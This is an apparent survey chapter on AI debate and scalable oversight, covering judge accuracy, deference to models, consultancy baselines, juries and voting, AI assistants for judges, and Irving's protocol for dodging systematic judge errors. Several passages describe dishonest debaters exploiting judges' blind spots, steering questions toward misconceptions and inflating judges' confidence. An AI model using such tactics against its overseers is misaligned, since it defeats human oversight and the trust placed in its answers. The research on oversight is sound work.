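In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four models 300 moral and political questions, asking each one five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently, and treated each model's answers as its beliefs. The models then debated these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the judge. All four won more often when they defended what they believed.

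This fits the idea that lying is a disadvantage, but the experiment can't establish it. The questions have no agreed answers, so nobody can say whether the judge was right. The debaters' beliefs may also have matched the judge's. If all the models think it is wrong to break a promise, a debater who says so will win without arguing any better. On average, about 85% of the judge's verdicts on a question favored the same side, whoever was debating, which suggests that its own opinions mattered a lot.

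GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who wrote them or what the writers believed, and it found arguments that went against the writer's beliefs clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewards these qualities could therefore favour the insincere debater, even though sincere debaters won more of these debates.

### When the judge defers to the model

Judges may also trust an AI system when they shouldn't because they know it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that this deference may explain part of a well-known success from 2022. Bowman and colleagues found that year that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. The experiment didn't involve debate, but it encouraged hopes that people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

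Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 attempts to answer questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. If they had been catching the model's mistakes by questioning it, one might expect those who sent more messages to do better.

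Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 65% alone. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she uses her own answer when she has one and copies the model's when she doesn't, she will score

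0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5%.

The judge does better than the model and much better than she would alone, but she has caught the model's mistakes only on questions she could already answer. As the questions become harder, she will know fewer answers and will copy the model almost every time.

The message counts are only indirect evidence, because people may have sent more messages when a question was hard. The pattern also didn't appear for questions about QuALITY stories. Recchia and colleagues think this is probably because participants had only five minutes, too little time to read a whole story, so answering what they knew and copying the rest wouldn't have helped them.

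In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who chatted with it 69%, and people who also saw a short argument for each answer 73%. The gap between that last group and the model was small enough to be chance.

In the larger experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also had a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74% of the time. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

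After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Many took the lack of contrary evidence as support for the answer. One person who had become more sure of a wrong answer about hearsay wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Experts also thought that only 39% of the lists' suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

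In a full debate, an opponent would try to supply the missing reasons for Option B. Neither experiment tested this, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. But the results show that a judge with time, a search engine and good intentions may still fail to improve on the accuracy of the model she is checking.

### Whether consultancy is too weak a baseline

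Most of the evidence that debate helps comes from comparing it with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that several experiments found consultancy to be worse under this condition. Critics object that no developer would use an adviser like that.

They prefer open consultancy, a term coined by AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be too, which is better than the 84% in Michael and colleagues' debates. Even if judges believed honest and dishonest consultants as often as they did in that study, open consultancy would be as accurate as debate once the consultant was right about 86% of the time.

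Recchia and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported gains over a consultant that defended its own answer, but the judges were AI models.

Defenders of assigned consultancy can reply that supervision matters most when the model is wrong. Assigning the wrong answer half the time lets the experimenter measure judges' errors with honest and dishonest consultants equally well, whereas a consultant who is right 95% of the time would give only about five false answers in 100 sessions. Michael and colleagues also intended the comparison as a worst case. The basic arrangement also occurs in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's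 answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

But assigned consultancy leaves out the danger Recchia and colleagues describe. A judge who knows the consultant is wrong half the time has good reason to be suspicious, but one who has seen it be right 19 times in a row may not look closely at the twentieth answer.

Another comparison gives the judge two separate consultancies, one for each answer. This tests whether debaters need to compete or whether hearing both sides is enough. When each speaker gives only one speech, this double consultancy looks like a debate to the judge, because neither speaker can reply to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate with both formats before the models were trained, but that models trained to win debates then helped judges more than models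 trained as consultants. Judges were also about as accurate after one round of debate as after two. The benefit seems to have come from what the models learned to say when they had an opponent, rather than from the judge seeing a rebuttal.

Each baseline answers a different question, so an experimenter should choose it according to what she wants to claim.

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What it means if debate does better |
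|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Only the question and the possible answers | The judge learned something from the debate |
| Extracts only | Evidence without arguments | The arguments helped as well as the evidence |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser, who is wrong half the time | An opponent helps against a dishonest adviser |
| Double consultancy | A separate case for each answer | Competition helps, as well as hearing both sides |
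| Open consultancy | One adviser, who chooses the answer | Debate improves on asking the model to defend its answer |
| Deference | The model's answer, which she always accepts | The judge's verdicts are more accurate than the model's answers |

Open consultancy with both error rates reported seems the most useful comparison for supervision. The experimenter can make up for the shortage of false answers by adding questions that the model is known to get wrong, as long as the judges don't notice that the model has become less reliable.

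### When the debaters are much stronger

Experiments can't yet test debate directly on systems much more capable than the judge. But existing results show that judges can sometimes learn from debaters who know more than they do, including AI debaters, and provide some evidence about what happens as debaters improve.

Michael and colleagues can compare only two levels of debater skill. When humans replaced GPT-4 as debaters, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with debate and fell from 80% to 74% with consultancy. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, but neither change is statistically significant on its own, and people differ from GPT-4 in more ways than skill. They also found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well. Better debaters should make that mistake less often, but dishonest debaters would improve as well.

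Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report in *FindTheFlaws* that, in both 2024 experiments with AI debaters, the same judge was more accurate when the debaters were more capable. They warn that this trend may not continue on harder questions, especially if debaters start to rely on hunches they can't fully explain.

If accuracy fell on harder questions, the designer would need to know why. The judge might find the debates harder to follow and make more random errors, which would weaken the training signal. Or it might become easier to win with a false answer, and then training would teach debaters to be dishonest. The designer can't tell which happened from accuracy alone, because both produce more wrong verdicts.

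It would help to know whether judges reject bad answers for the right reasons. *FindTheFlaws* provides questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with long solutions in which experts have marked the mistakes. In some of the programming examples, a program is faulty but the argument against it is based on the wrong fault. A judge who accepts such an argument gives the right verdict, but might just as easily accept a similar argument against a program that works.

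*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games, including debate. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict how often one player will beat another. For a given difference in rating, debate did best, but successful oversight became less likely in all four games as the stronger system improved. Even if debate is the best method available, it may still fail against a sufficiently strong system.

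The largest uncertainty is about strategies that nobody has tried. Irving and Askell want experiments to establish whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and point out that a test with ordinary debaters could miss a dishonest strategy that better debaters would discover. Michael and colleagues accept that their own experiment could have missed one. Their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily or not thought of the most effective approach.

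Experimenters can look for such strategies by letting debaters practise against the same judge and selecting those who win most often with false answers. They can also keep the judge fixed, use increasingly strong debaters, and measure how *d*′ changes. If it rises or stays level over a wide range of debater strength, that is some reason to expect debate to work a little beyond that range. If it starts to fall, the designer has found roughly where this judge stops being good enough.

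## Selecting, training and combining judges

If a judge isn't good enough, the designer can look for a better one, train the current one, or ask several judges and count their votes. How much this helps depends on how a judge's ability affects her verdicts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that a slightly better judge could give much better verdicts.

### The threshold hypothesis

Irving and Askell suggest that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some level of ability and worsens those of judges below it. A judge above the threshold may be biased but corrects herself when somebody points out the bias, while a judge below it accepts whatever supports her opinion and won't listen to anyone who explains why her evidence is bad.

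If they are right, a little training could help a judge just below the threshold a great deal, but even a lot of training might not help a judge far below it.

Irving and Askell give two reasons the hypothesis might fail. There may be a very wide range of judge ability in which debate neither reliably helps nor reliably harms. Or the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. For example, a judge who easily spots a bad argument about melting ice may miss one about statistics. Irving and Askell also don't know whether people in general are above or below the threshold.

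One experiment suggests that weaker judges can gain more from debate than stronger ones. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the AI judge in their mathematics experiment, Alice's reply to Bob's criticism helped the weakened judge more than the ordinary one. Training with the weakened judge and a reply nearly matched the accuracy of training with the ordinary judge and no reply. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because both judges may have been above the threshold.

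### Looking for superjudges

Irving and Askell compare judging with forecasting. Some amateurs in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project predicted world events much better than their peers and better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams. They succeeded because of particular methods and habits of thought, both of which improved with practice. Brief training in probability also made forecasters in general more accurate one or two years later. Irving and Askell hope similar research could find, train or assemble "superjudges".

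The designer first has to distinguish good judges from lucky ones. Suppose she gives 100 candidates 20 debates each, and every candidate has a 60% chance of judging each debate correctly. There is an 80% chance that at least one of them will get 17 or more right. That person looks like a superjudge but will probably get about 12 right on the next 20. So the designer has to test her best candidates again on new questions. Superforecasters passed this kind of test, since their scores didn't fall back towards the average.

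Forecasting is easier to score than judging because the outcome eventually becomes known. Debate is meant for questions with no answer key, so Irving and Askell would like to identify good judges without one. They suggest comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time to think. But this can exclude good judges. If 70% of candidates share a mistake, selecting those who agree with the majority will remove the 30% who avoided it.

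Better judges may not benefit from debate. Parrish and colleagues kept only the better half of their candidate judges, and the arguments still didn't help.

For training, Irving and Askell list practice, peer review, tournaments, lessons in avoiding bias, and argument mapping, which means diagramming how the parts of an argument support each other. They don't know which works best. A short practice session is not enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people judged a practice case with immediate feedback before the real one, and rhetorical tricks still shifted their verdicts.

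The hardest question is whether a judge's ability carries over to new subjects. Expertise often doesn't, and political experts may be worse than non-experts at forecasting politics. Irving and Askell think that skill at evaluating arguments might carry over where knowledge doesn't, but they present this as something to test. A designer could choose judges by their results in physics debates and then compare them with unselected judges in law, history and medicine. If the chosen judges lost their advantage outside physics, she'd have little reason to trust them with arguments from a new AI system.

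Judging debates also differs from forecasting elections because debaters learn in training what works on the judge. A judge who scores 85% against ordinary debaters may do much worse once those debaters have practised against her, so the designer should choose judges after that practice.

Even if superjudges are reliable, there might be too few of them to judge all the debates needed for training. Irving and Askell can't rule out that training would need tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. Superjudges might then be more useful supervising other judges, or giving verdicts that a model learns to predict.

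### What a majority vote adds

The other option is to combine the judges already available. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members.

Suppose seven judges read the same debate, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least four of them are. There are 35 ways to choose which four judges are right, and each has a probability of 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ ≈ 0.0083, so the chance that exactly four are right is about 0.290. Adding the chances for five, six and seven gives

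0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.710.

In general, if *n* is odd and each judge is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. When *p* is above one half, this approaches certainty as the jury grows. When *p* is below one half, it approaches zero. Voting therefore has a threshold of its own, and a larger jury of bad judges is worse than a small one.

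The last column of the table assumes that the judges decide independently half the time. The other half of the time, something such as a misleading phrase gives them all the same opinion, which is right in 60% of those cases.

| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, with one shared opinion half the time |
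|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

With shared opinions, no jury can do better than 80%, however large it is.

A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence when judges can share an opinion. If the seven judges were always independent, a 7–0 vote would be right about 94% of the time. If they share an opinion half the time, a 7–0 vote is right only 61% of the time, because it usually means that something influenced them all. A 6–1 vote is right 88% of the time, since the one dissenter shows that the judges voted independently. *When Consensus Acquits*, which discusses the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, points out that the standard theory's assumptions exclude this problem, so in that theory more votes for guilt always make guilt more likely.

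Judges' average accuracy can be a misleading guide to the accuracy of their majority vote. Suppose judges are each right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, where a common misconception fools them, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of seven judges is right 99.7% of the time on the first half but only 13% on the second, or 56% overall. The jury is less accurate than a single judge, even though the judges' mistakes on each question are independent. The designer therefore needs to know which kinds of question the judges do worse than chance on.

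Shared mistakes also limit what juries of AI models can add. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten three-member juries that could be formed from the top five models, the best was right 89.61% of the time, and some did worse than the single judge. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the share of wrong votes has a variance of

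*ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

Seven uncorrelated judges reduce the variance to a seventh, but seven judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it only as much as 1.75 independent judges would.

### Giving confident judges more weight

A simple majority vote gives each judge equal weight, however sure each one is. Suppose one of three independent judges has a 90% chance of being right about a particular debate and the other two have a 60% chance each. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the designer would do better to follow the first judge alone. When judges are independent, the best weight for a judge whose chance of being right is *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This gives the first judge a weight of 2.2 and the other two 0.4 each, so the other two together can't outvote the first.

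This works only if the judges estimate their own reliability accurately. If the first judge claims to be right 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, the designer will give it so much weight that she ignores the other two judges, who are just as good. She then gets 60% accuracy instead of the 65% that an ordinary vote would give.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British institute AISI, asks whether weighting human judgements by confidence would improve the training of AI systems. It distinguishes two methods: giving less weight to verdicts the judge was unsure about, and giving less weight to judges whose stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second method needs a record of each judge's past verdicts on questions with known answers, but it protects better against judges who are always sure of themselves.

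### An experiment with 507 human judges

Carro and colleagues tested several of these ideas in 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government supported exploratory research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.

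Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant either read one debate or questioned a single Claude consultant. They chose a statement and gave their confidence both before and after doing so.

The researchers also asked people beforehand about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about it, to see whether debate corrected more judges than it misled.

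Some participants then discussed the debate with one to three other people for 3 to 10 minutes. Others discussed it with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements. For the voting results, the researchers afterwards formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, so the members of each group never met as a jury.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
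|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

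After correction for the number of tests, only the improvements in the debate row and the two voting rows were statistically significant. Of the 92 people in the debate condition, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

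The debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief, which about half of the judges held. Those judges were right only 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it, while the others went from 62% to 70%. Starting so low left the group plenty of room to improve. Its final score, 53 right answers out of 92, was nine points above the consultancy group's, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The score is also too close to half to rule out guessing.

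Everyone in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered again before the discussion started, so their answers provide further evidence. Adding them to the 92 people in the debate condition gives 324 judges. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right statement and 25 switching away from it. So the debates probably did help, by about 10 percentage points rather than 16. An accuracy of 58.6% would still be a noisy training signal.

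Most of the 19-point improvement in the votes came from the debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time will produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time, close to the 62.5% the researchers observed. Voting therefore seems to have raised accuracy about four points above that of individual judges. Before the debate, when judges were slightly worse than chance, voting seems to have lowered accuracy further.

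Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did, both before and after the debate. Before the debate, the weighted vote was right in 33 groups and the simple majority in 31. Afterwards, the figures were 47 and 45, a gain of 14 for both kinds of vote.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. Across the debate and human discussion conditions, judges were right 61.3% of the time. Those who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy to 75% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. Training a model only on confident verdicts therefore gives it more accurate feedback, but from fewer debates. If judges are most confident about easy questions, it also excludes the hard questions on which supervision matters most. Debaters who are rewarded only when the judge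 is confident also have an incentive to make the judge overconfident.

Discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. Among those who talked to others, confidence rose from 66 to 71 while the number of right answers fell from 80 to 79. AISI also asks whether letting people discuss their judgements before giving them improves training. The agenda cites earlier research in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy. Perhaps these judges had little to tell each other because they had all just read the same debate. Discussion might help more in a longer debate, where one judge could notice an error the others missed.

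The researchers also tested whether what judges learn from one debate helps them answer a related question. For example, after a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, they asked judges whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly above chance. This was about the same as when the question matched the debate, though the uncertainty allows for a difference of 13 to 15 points in either direction. The test also measured whether a belief spreads to a related fact, so it is weak evidence about whether someone who judges physics well would also judge law well.

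The choice of questions limits what the experiment can show. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources, but no subject expert checked them. The questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, and none required a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also chose the statements the debaters defended, and the debaters were not trained against these judges. The experiment therefore shows how people fare on average against a capable model, and a model that had learned their weaknesses could mislead them far more.

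### AI judges and AI juries

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before AI judges, including judges with no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

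Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. These judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could mislead them on more questions than it could help them with.

The researchers created judges with false beliefs by instructing some models to hold them. The results of debate then differed considerably between models. Claude Sonnet 4 became more attached to whichever belief it had been given, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when that belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly recovered, with its accuracy rising from 4% to 20%. The instructions asked judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it for good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

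These results complicate the threshold hypothesis. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debater to learn from it, and Gemma too weak to follow it. If so, debate would help only judges whose ability falls between a lower and an upper limit. But the human judges, who were probably furthest behind the debaters, did benefit. The researchers call their explanation tentative because people and models differ in much more than ability.

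The researchers also made juries of three or seven AI judges by giving a narrow majority one belief and the minority the other. The majority had the true belief in half of the juries, so the design itself produced an accuracy near 50%. The effect of discussion among the judges is more interesting than that figure.

In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8%. When the jury had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%. Requiring consensus was especially damaging when the majority had been right, lowering those juries' accuracy from 93% to 82%.

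Judges in the minority were also more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. When judges did not have to reach consensus, 26% of minority judges who had been given the true belief abandoned the right answer, while 18% of those given the false belief switched to it. This happened even though the judges given the true belief were more confident. Voting without discussion avoided the problem, though its small gains in accuracy could have been due to chance.

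Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed juries, which had seven members drawn from five models and given different personal backgrounds. In juries of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. The researchers can't tell whether the different models or the different backgrounds accounted for the difference, and they didn't test voting in mixed juries. Enlarging a jury of copies from three to seven made no significant difference under any procedure.

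*SLMJury* also found that discussion did not help AI judges. In its tests, no group that discussed an answer did better than its strongest member did alone. The paper notes that other ways of combining judgements might work better.

### Juries that are hard to fool

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider what happens when debaters search for a judge's mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the danger. A jury's reliability depends on how it does on the worst claim a debater could steer the argument to, because a dishonest debater won't pick claims at random.

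Combining judges with different blind spots makes it harder, though not impossible, for a dishonest debater to find a claim that fools them. Suppose a judge consistently misjudges 2% of claims, and the debater can end the debate on any of 100 claims. There is an 87% chance that at least one of them will fool her. Adding two judges with the same blind spots doesn't help. If the three judges' blind spots are unrelated, a majority will be wrong on only about 0.12% of claims, and the chance that at least one of the 100 claims will fool them falls to 11%. But if the debater can choose among 1,000 claims, that chance rises to 69%.

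Voudouris and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the judges' confidence, how to make a jury diverse, whether its members should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI models. Mixing the two is promising if they make different mistakes. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

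Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. If someone could always pick the right answer when either had it, the combined accuracy would be 78%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures, and human and AI answers. Even when they used the test results to choose the best rule for each combination, average accuracy was 0.3 points below the better single source. To benefit from two judges who make different mistakes, a designer therefore also needs some sign of which one is wrong in a given case.

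### Giving the judge an AI assistant

The designer could let an AI model help the judge instead of adding it to the jury. Shi and colleagues cite several works, including Voudouris and colleagues' *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), in favour of using AI to strengthen human judgement, on which AI training still depends. AISI asks whether people would use such help well, since they might ignore it out of overconfidence or follow it without question.

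Shi and colleagues found that people followed the assistant too often. In one condition, the assistant offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, it divided the task into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three suggested answers, and 64.5% with the divided task.

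But these averages combine large losses on some questions with gains on others. On questions that the AI model got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy fell from 37% to 21% with the first method and from 36% to 22% with the second. On questions the model got right, human accuracy rose by 7 and 11.5 points respectively. People's answers had become more like the assistant's, which made them less able to catch its mistakes.

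Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On questions about deception, when the assistant preferred a wrong answer but one of the other two was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer the assistant preferred, so some of the wrong answers' appeal must have come from its reasons. In the second method, the assistant filled in so many parts of the tasks that people mostly checked its work instead of contributing their own. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so they don't prove that the assistance caused the change.

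This is a reason to record a debate judge's verdict and credence before showing her any assistant's opinion. The designer can then see how often the assistant corrects her and how often it misleads her, and can keep her first answer as an independent vote. The assistant might also do less harm if it only looked up facts or ran checks that the judge requested.

Judges also have to decide how long to think. AISI points out that more time per verdict means fewer verdicts. Ideally, it says, people should decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions and spend their time on those in between. AISI also notes that people who audit AI systems may see almost only harmless behaviour, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. A designer could check whether her judges are still paying attention by adding debates in which she knows the more plausible side is wrong.

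## Allowing for the errors that remain

Even a careful, well-trained judge will get some verdicts wrong. Asking her the same question again corrects only some of her mistakes.

### Why asking again isn't enough

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time about a certain kind of claim, and her mistakes come from carelessness, so each attempt is independent of the last. If she judges a claim three times and the designer takes the majority, the result is right with probability

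0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784,

or about 78%. With eleven attempts it would be about 92%.

Now suppose that she is always right about 70% of the claims and always wrong about the other 30%, because she misunderstands something about them. Her accuracy is 70% whether she makes one attempt, three or eleven. The designer may even trust her more, because she never contradicts herself.

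Rewording a question sometimes reveals a mistake that repeating it would miss. A judge may approve of an operation when she hears that 90% of patients survive it, and disapprove when she hears that 10% die. Asking her both ways shows that at least one of her answers is wrong. Rewording helps only if the wording caused the mistake. For example, a judge who believes that heavy objects fall faster in a vacuum will be wrong however the designer words the question.

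### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule under which a debate can reach the right result even though the judge is systematically wrong about some questions.

He treats the judge as an oracle, which in computer science is a device that answers questions without revealing how. In symbols,

*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*,

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of answers, and Δ*Y* means that *H* gives each answer with some probability. This allows for a person who answers the same question differently on different days.

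A debate is a shortcut for a much larger procedure, which Irving calls *M*, that would consult *H* about every argument either side could make. Theories of debate usually assume that *M* would give a safe answer if anyone had time to run it. He thinks this is a strong assumption, because *M* would have to avoid all the judge's systematic errors by choosing different questions. So he starts with a weaker procedure that would be safe with an error-free judge but isn't safe with the real one.

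He then assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution *μ*. If *ε* is 0.05, *H* is wrong on at most one question in twenty. Nobody needs to know which ones, but if the designer knows where some of the errors are, she can deal with those separately.

The debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it.
2. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he will reject the judge's answers. The set can cover at most a fraction *ε* of *μ*.
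3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument still succeeds.

Suppose Alice's claim is false, but the judge would accept it because of her errors. If the assumption is true, all of those errors fit within Bob's allowance. He can replace each wrong answer with the right one, and Alice will lose as she would with an error-free judge. Bob doesn't have to convince the judge that her answers are wrong, which might be impossible.

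But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support her claim, the judge decides whether each one does, and these are the only questions that count towards the allowance. If *ε* is 5%, Bob can change four answers. If the judge accepted 66 papers, Alice keeps her majority with 62. If the judge accepted 50, she is left with 46 and loses, even if all 50 verdicts were right. An argument with twenty necessary steps would also fail, because Bob could change one of the twenty answers.

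Irving concludes that, with debaters who have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors in a fraction *ε* of the answers. He is less sure about debaters with limited computing power, because Bob could use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

Even a small fraction of all possible questions is far too many for Bob to list. Irving's solution uses saved copies, as in cross-examination. Once the debaters know the question, the software copies Bob and asks this copy, which Irving calls Cliff, whether to reject each answer. It resets Cliff after every use, so he can't change his policy during the debate. The designer also tests Cliff on random questions from *μ*. If the allowance is 1%, he should reject about 10 out of 1,000, and 30 rejections would show that he exceeds it.

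Cliff may have to think a lot in advance, because he needs a policy for every question that could come up. Irving would like Cliff to develop this policy as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to arrange that. The same question can arise in different parts of a debate, so the designer can't simply give each part its own share of the allowance.

### Which questions to count

A judge's error rate depends on the questions she gets. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

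Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and all of her errors involve a statistical idea that she misunderstands. During training, the debaters then learn to steer their questions toward that idea, so that she is wrong about 30% of the questions they ask her.

| | Out of 10,000 ordinary questions | Out of 10,000 questions in debates |
|---|---|---|
| Questions she misunderstands | 100 | 3,000 |
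| Other questions | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Her error rate | 1% | 30% |

The judge would still score 99% on a test of ordinary questions. But if each debate ends with one question to her, 30% of debates will end with a wrong answer. Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough to make debate safe.

The designer could allow Bob to change the judge's answers to 1% of the questions in a debate, but he could then correct only a thirtieth of the judge's errors. Raising the allowance to 30% would let him correct them all, but many sound arguments would fail. In the example of the 99 papers, Bob could then change 29 answers, so Alice would need the judge to accept 79 papers instead of 50.

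An allowance of 1% of ordinary questions covers everything the judge misunderstands, but Bob can use it on any other 1% instead. All the questions in a debate about corrosion in one type of reactor might make up far less than 1% of ordinary questions. Bob could then overwrite every answer, so Alice could never establish anything about the reactor.

The designer can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, though she may not know the natural distribution of questions. She still has to assume something about how often the judge answers those questions wrong. The questions can change as training continues, so a test of the judge on last month's debates may be out of date.

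### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could set *ε*. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but an experimenter can't count a judge's errors on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more. For example, a designer could give a sample of the judge's questions to a team of specialists with a week to work on each. If the specialists disagree with the judge on 3% of them, that gives some idea of *ε*. But the figure leaves out any mistakes that the judge and the specialists share. The designer also has to know *μ* to draw the sample, which Irving admits is hard.

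His other suggestion was to set *ε* according to what users can tolerate. The designer would raise it until debates stopped making progress on the intended task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing" but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. The resulting value may be too low. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time but debates become useless when *ε* is above 2%, the designer will choose about 2%, and Bob won't be able to correct all of the judge's errors.

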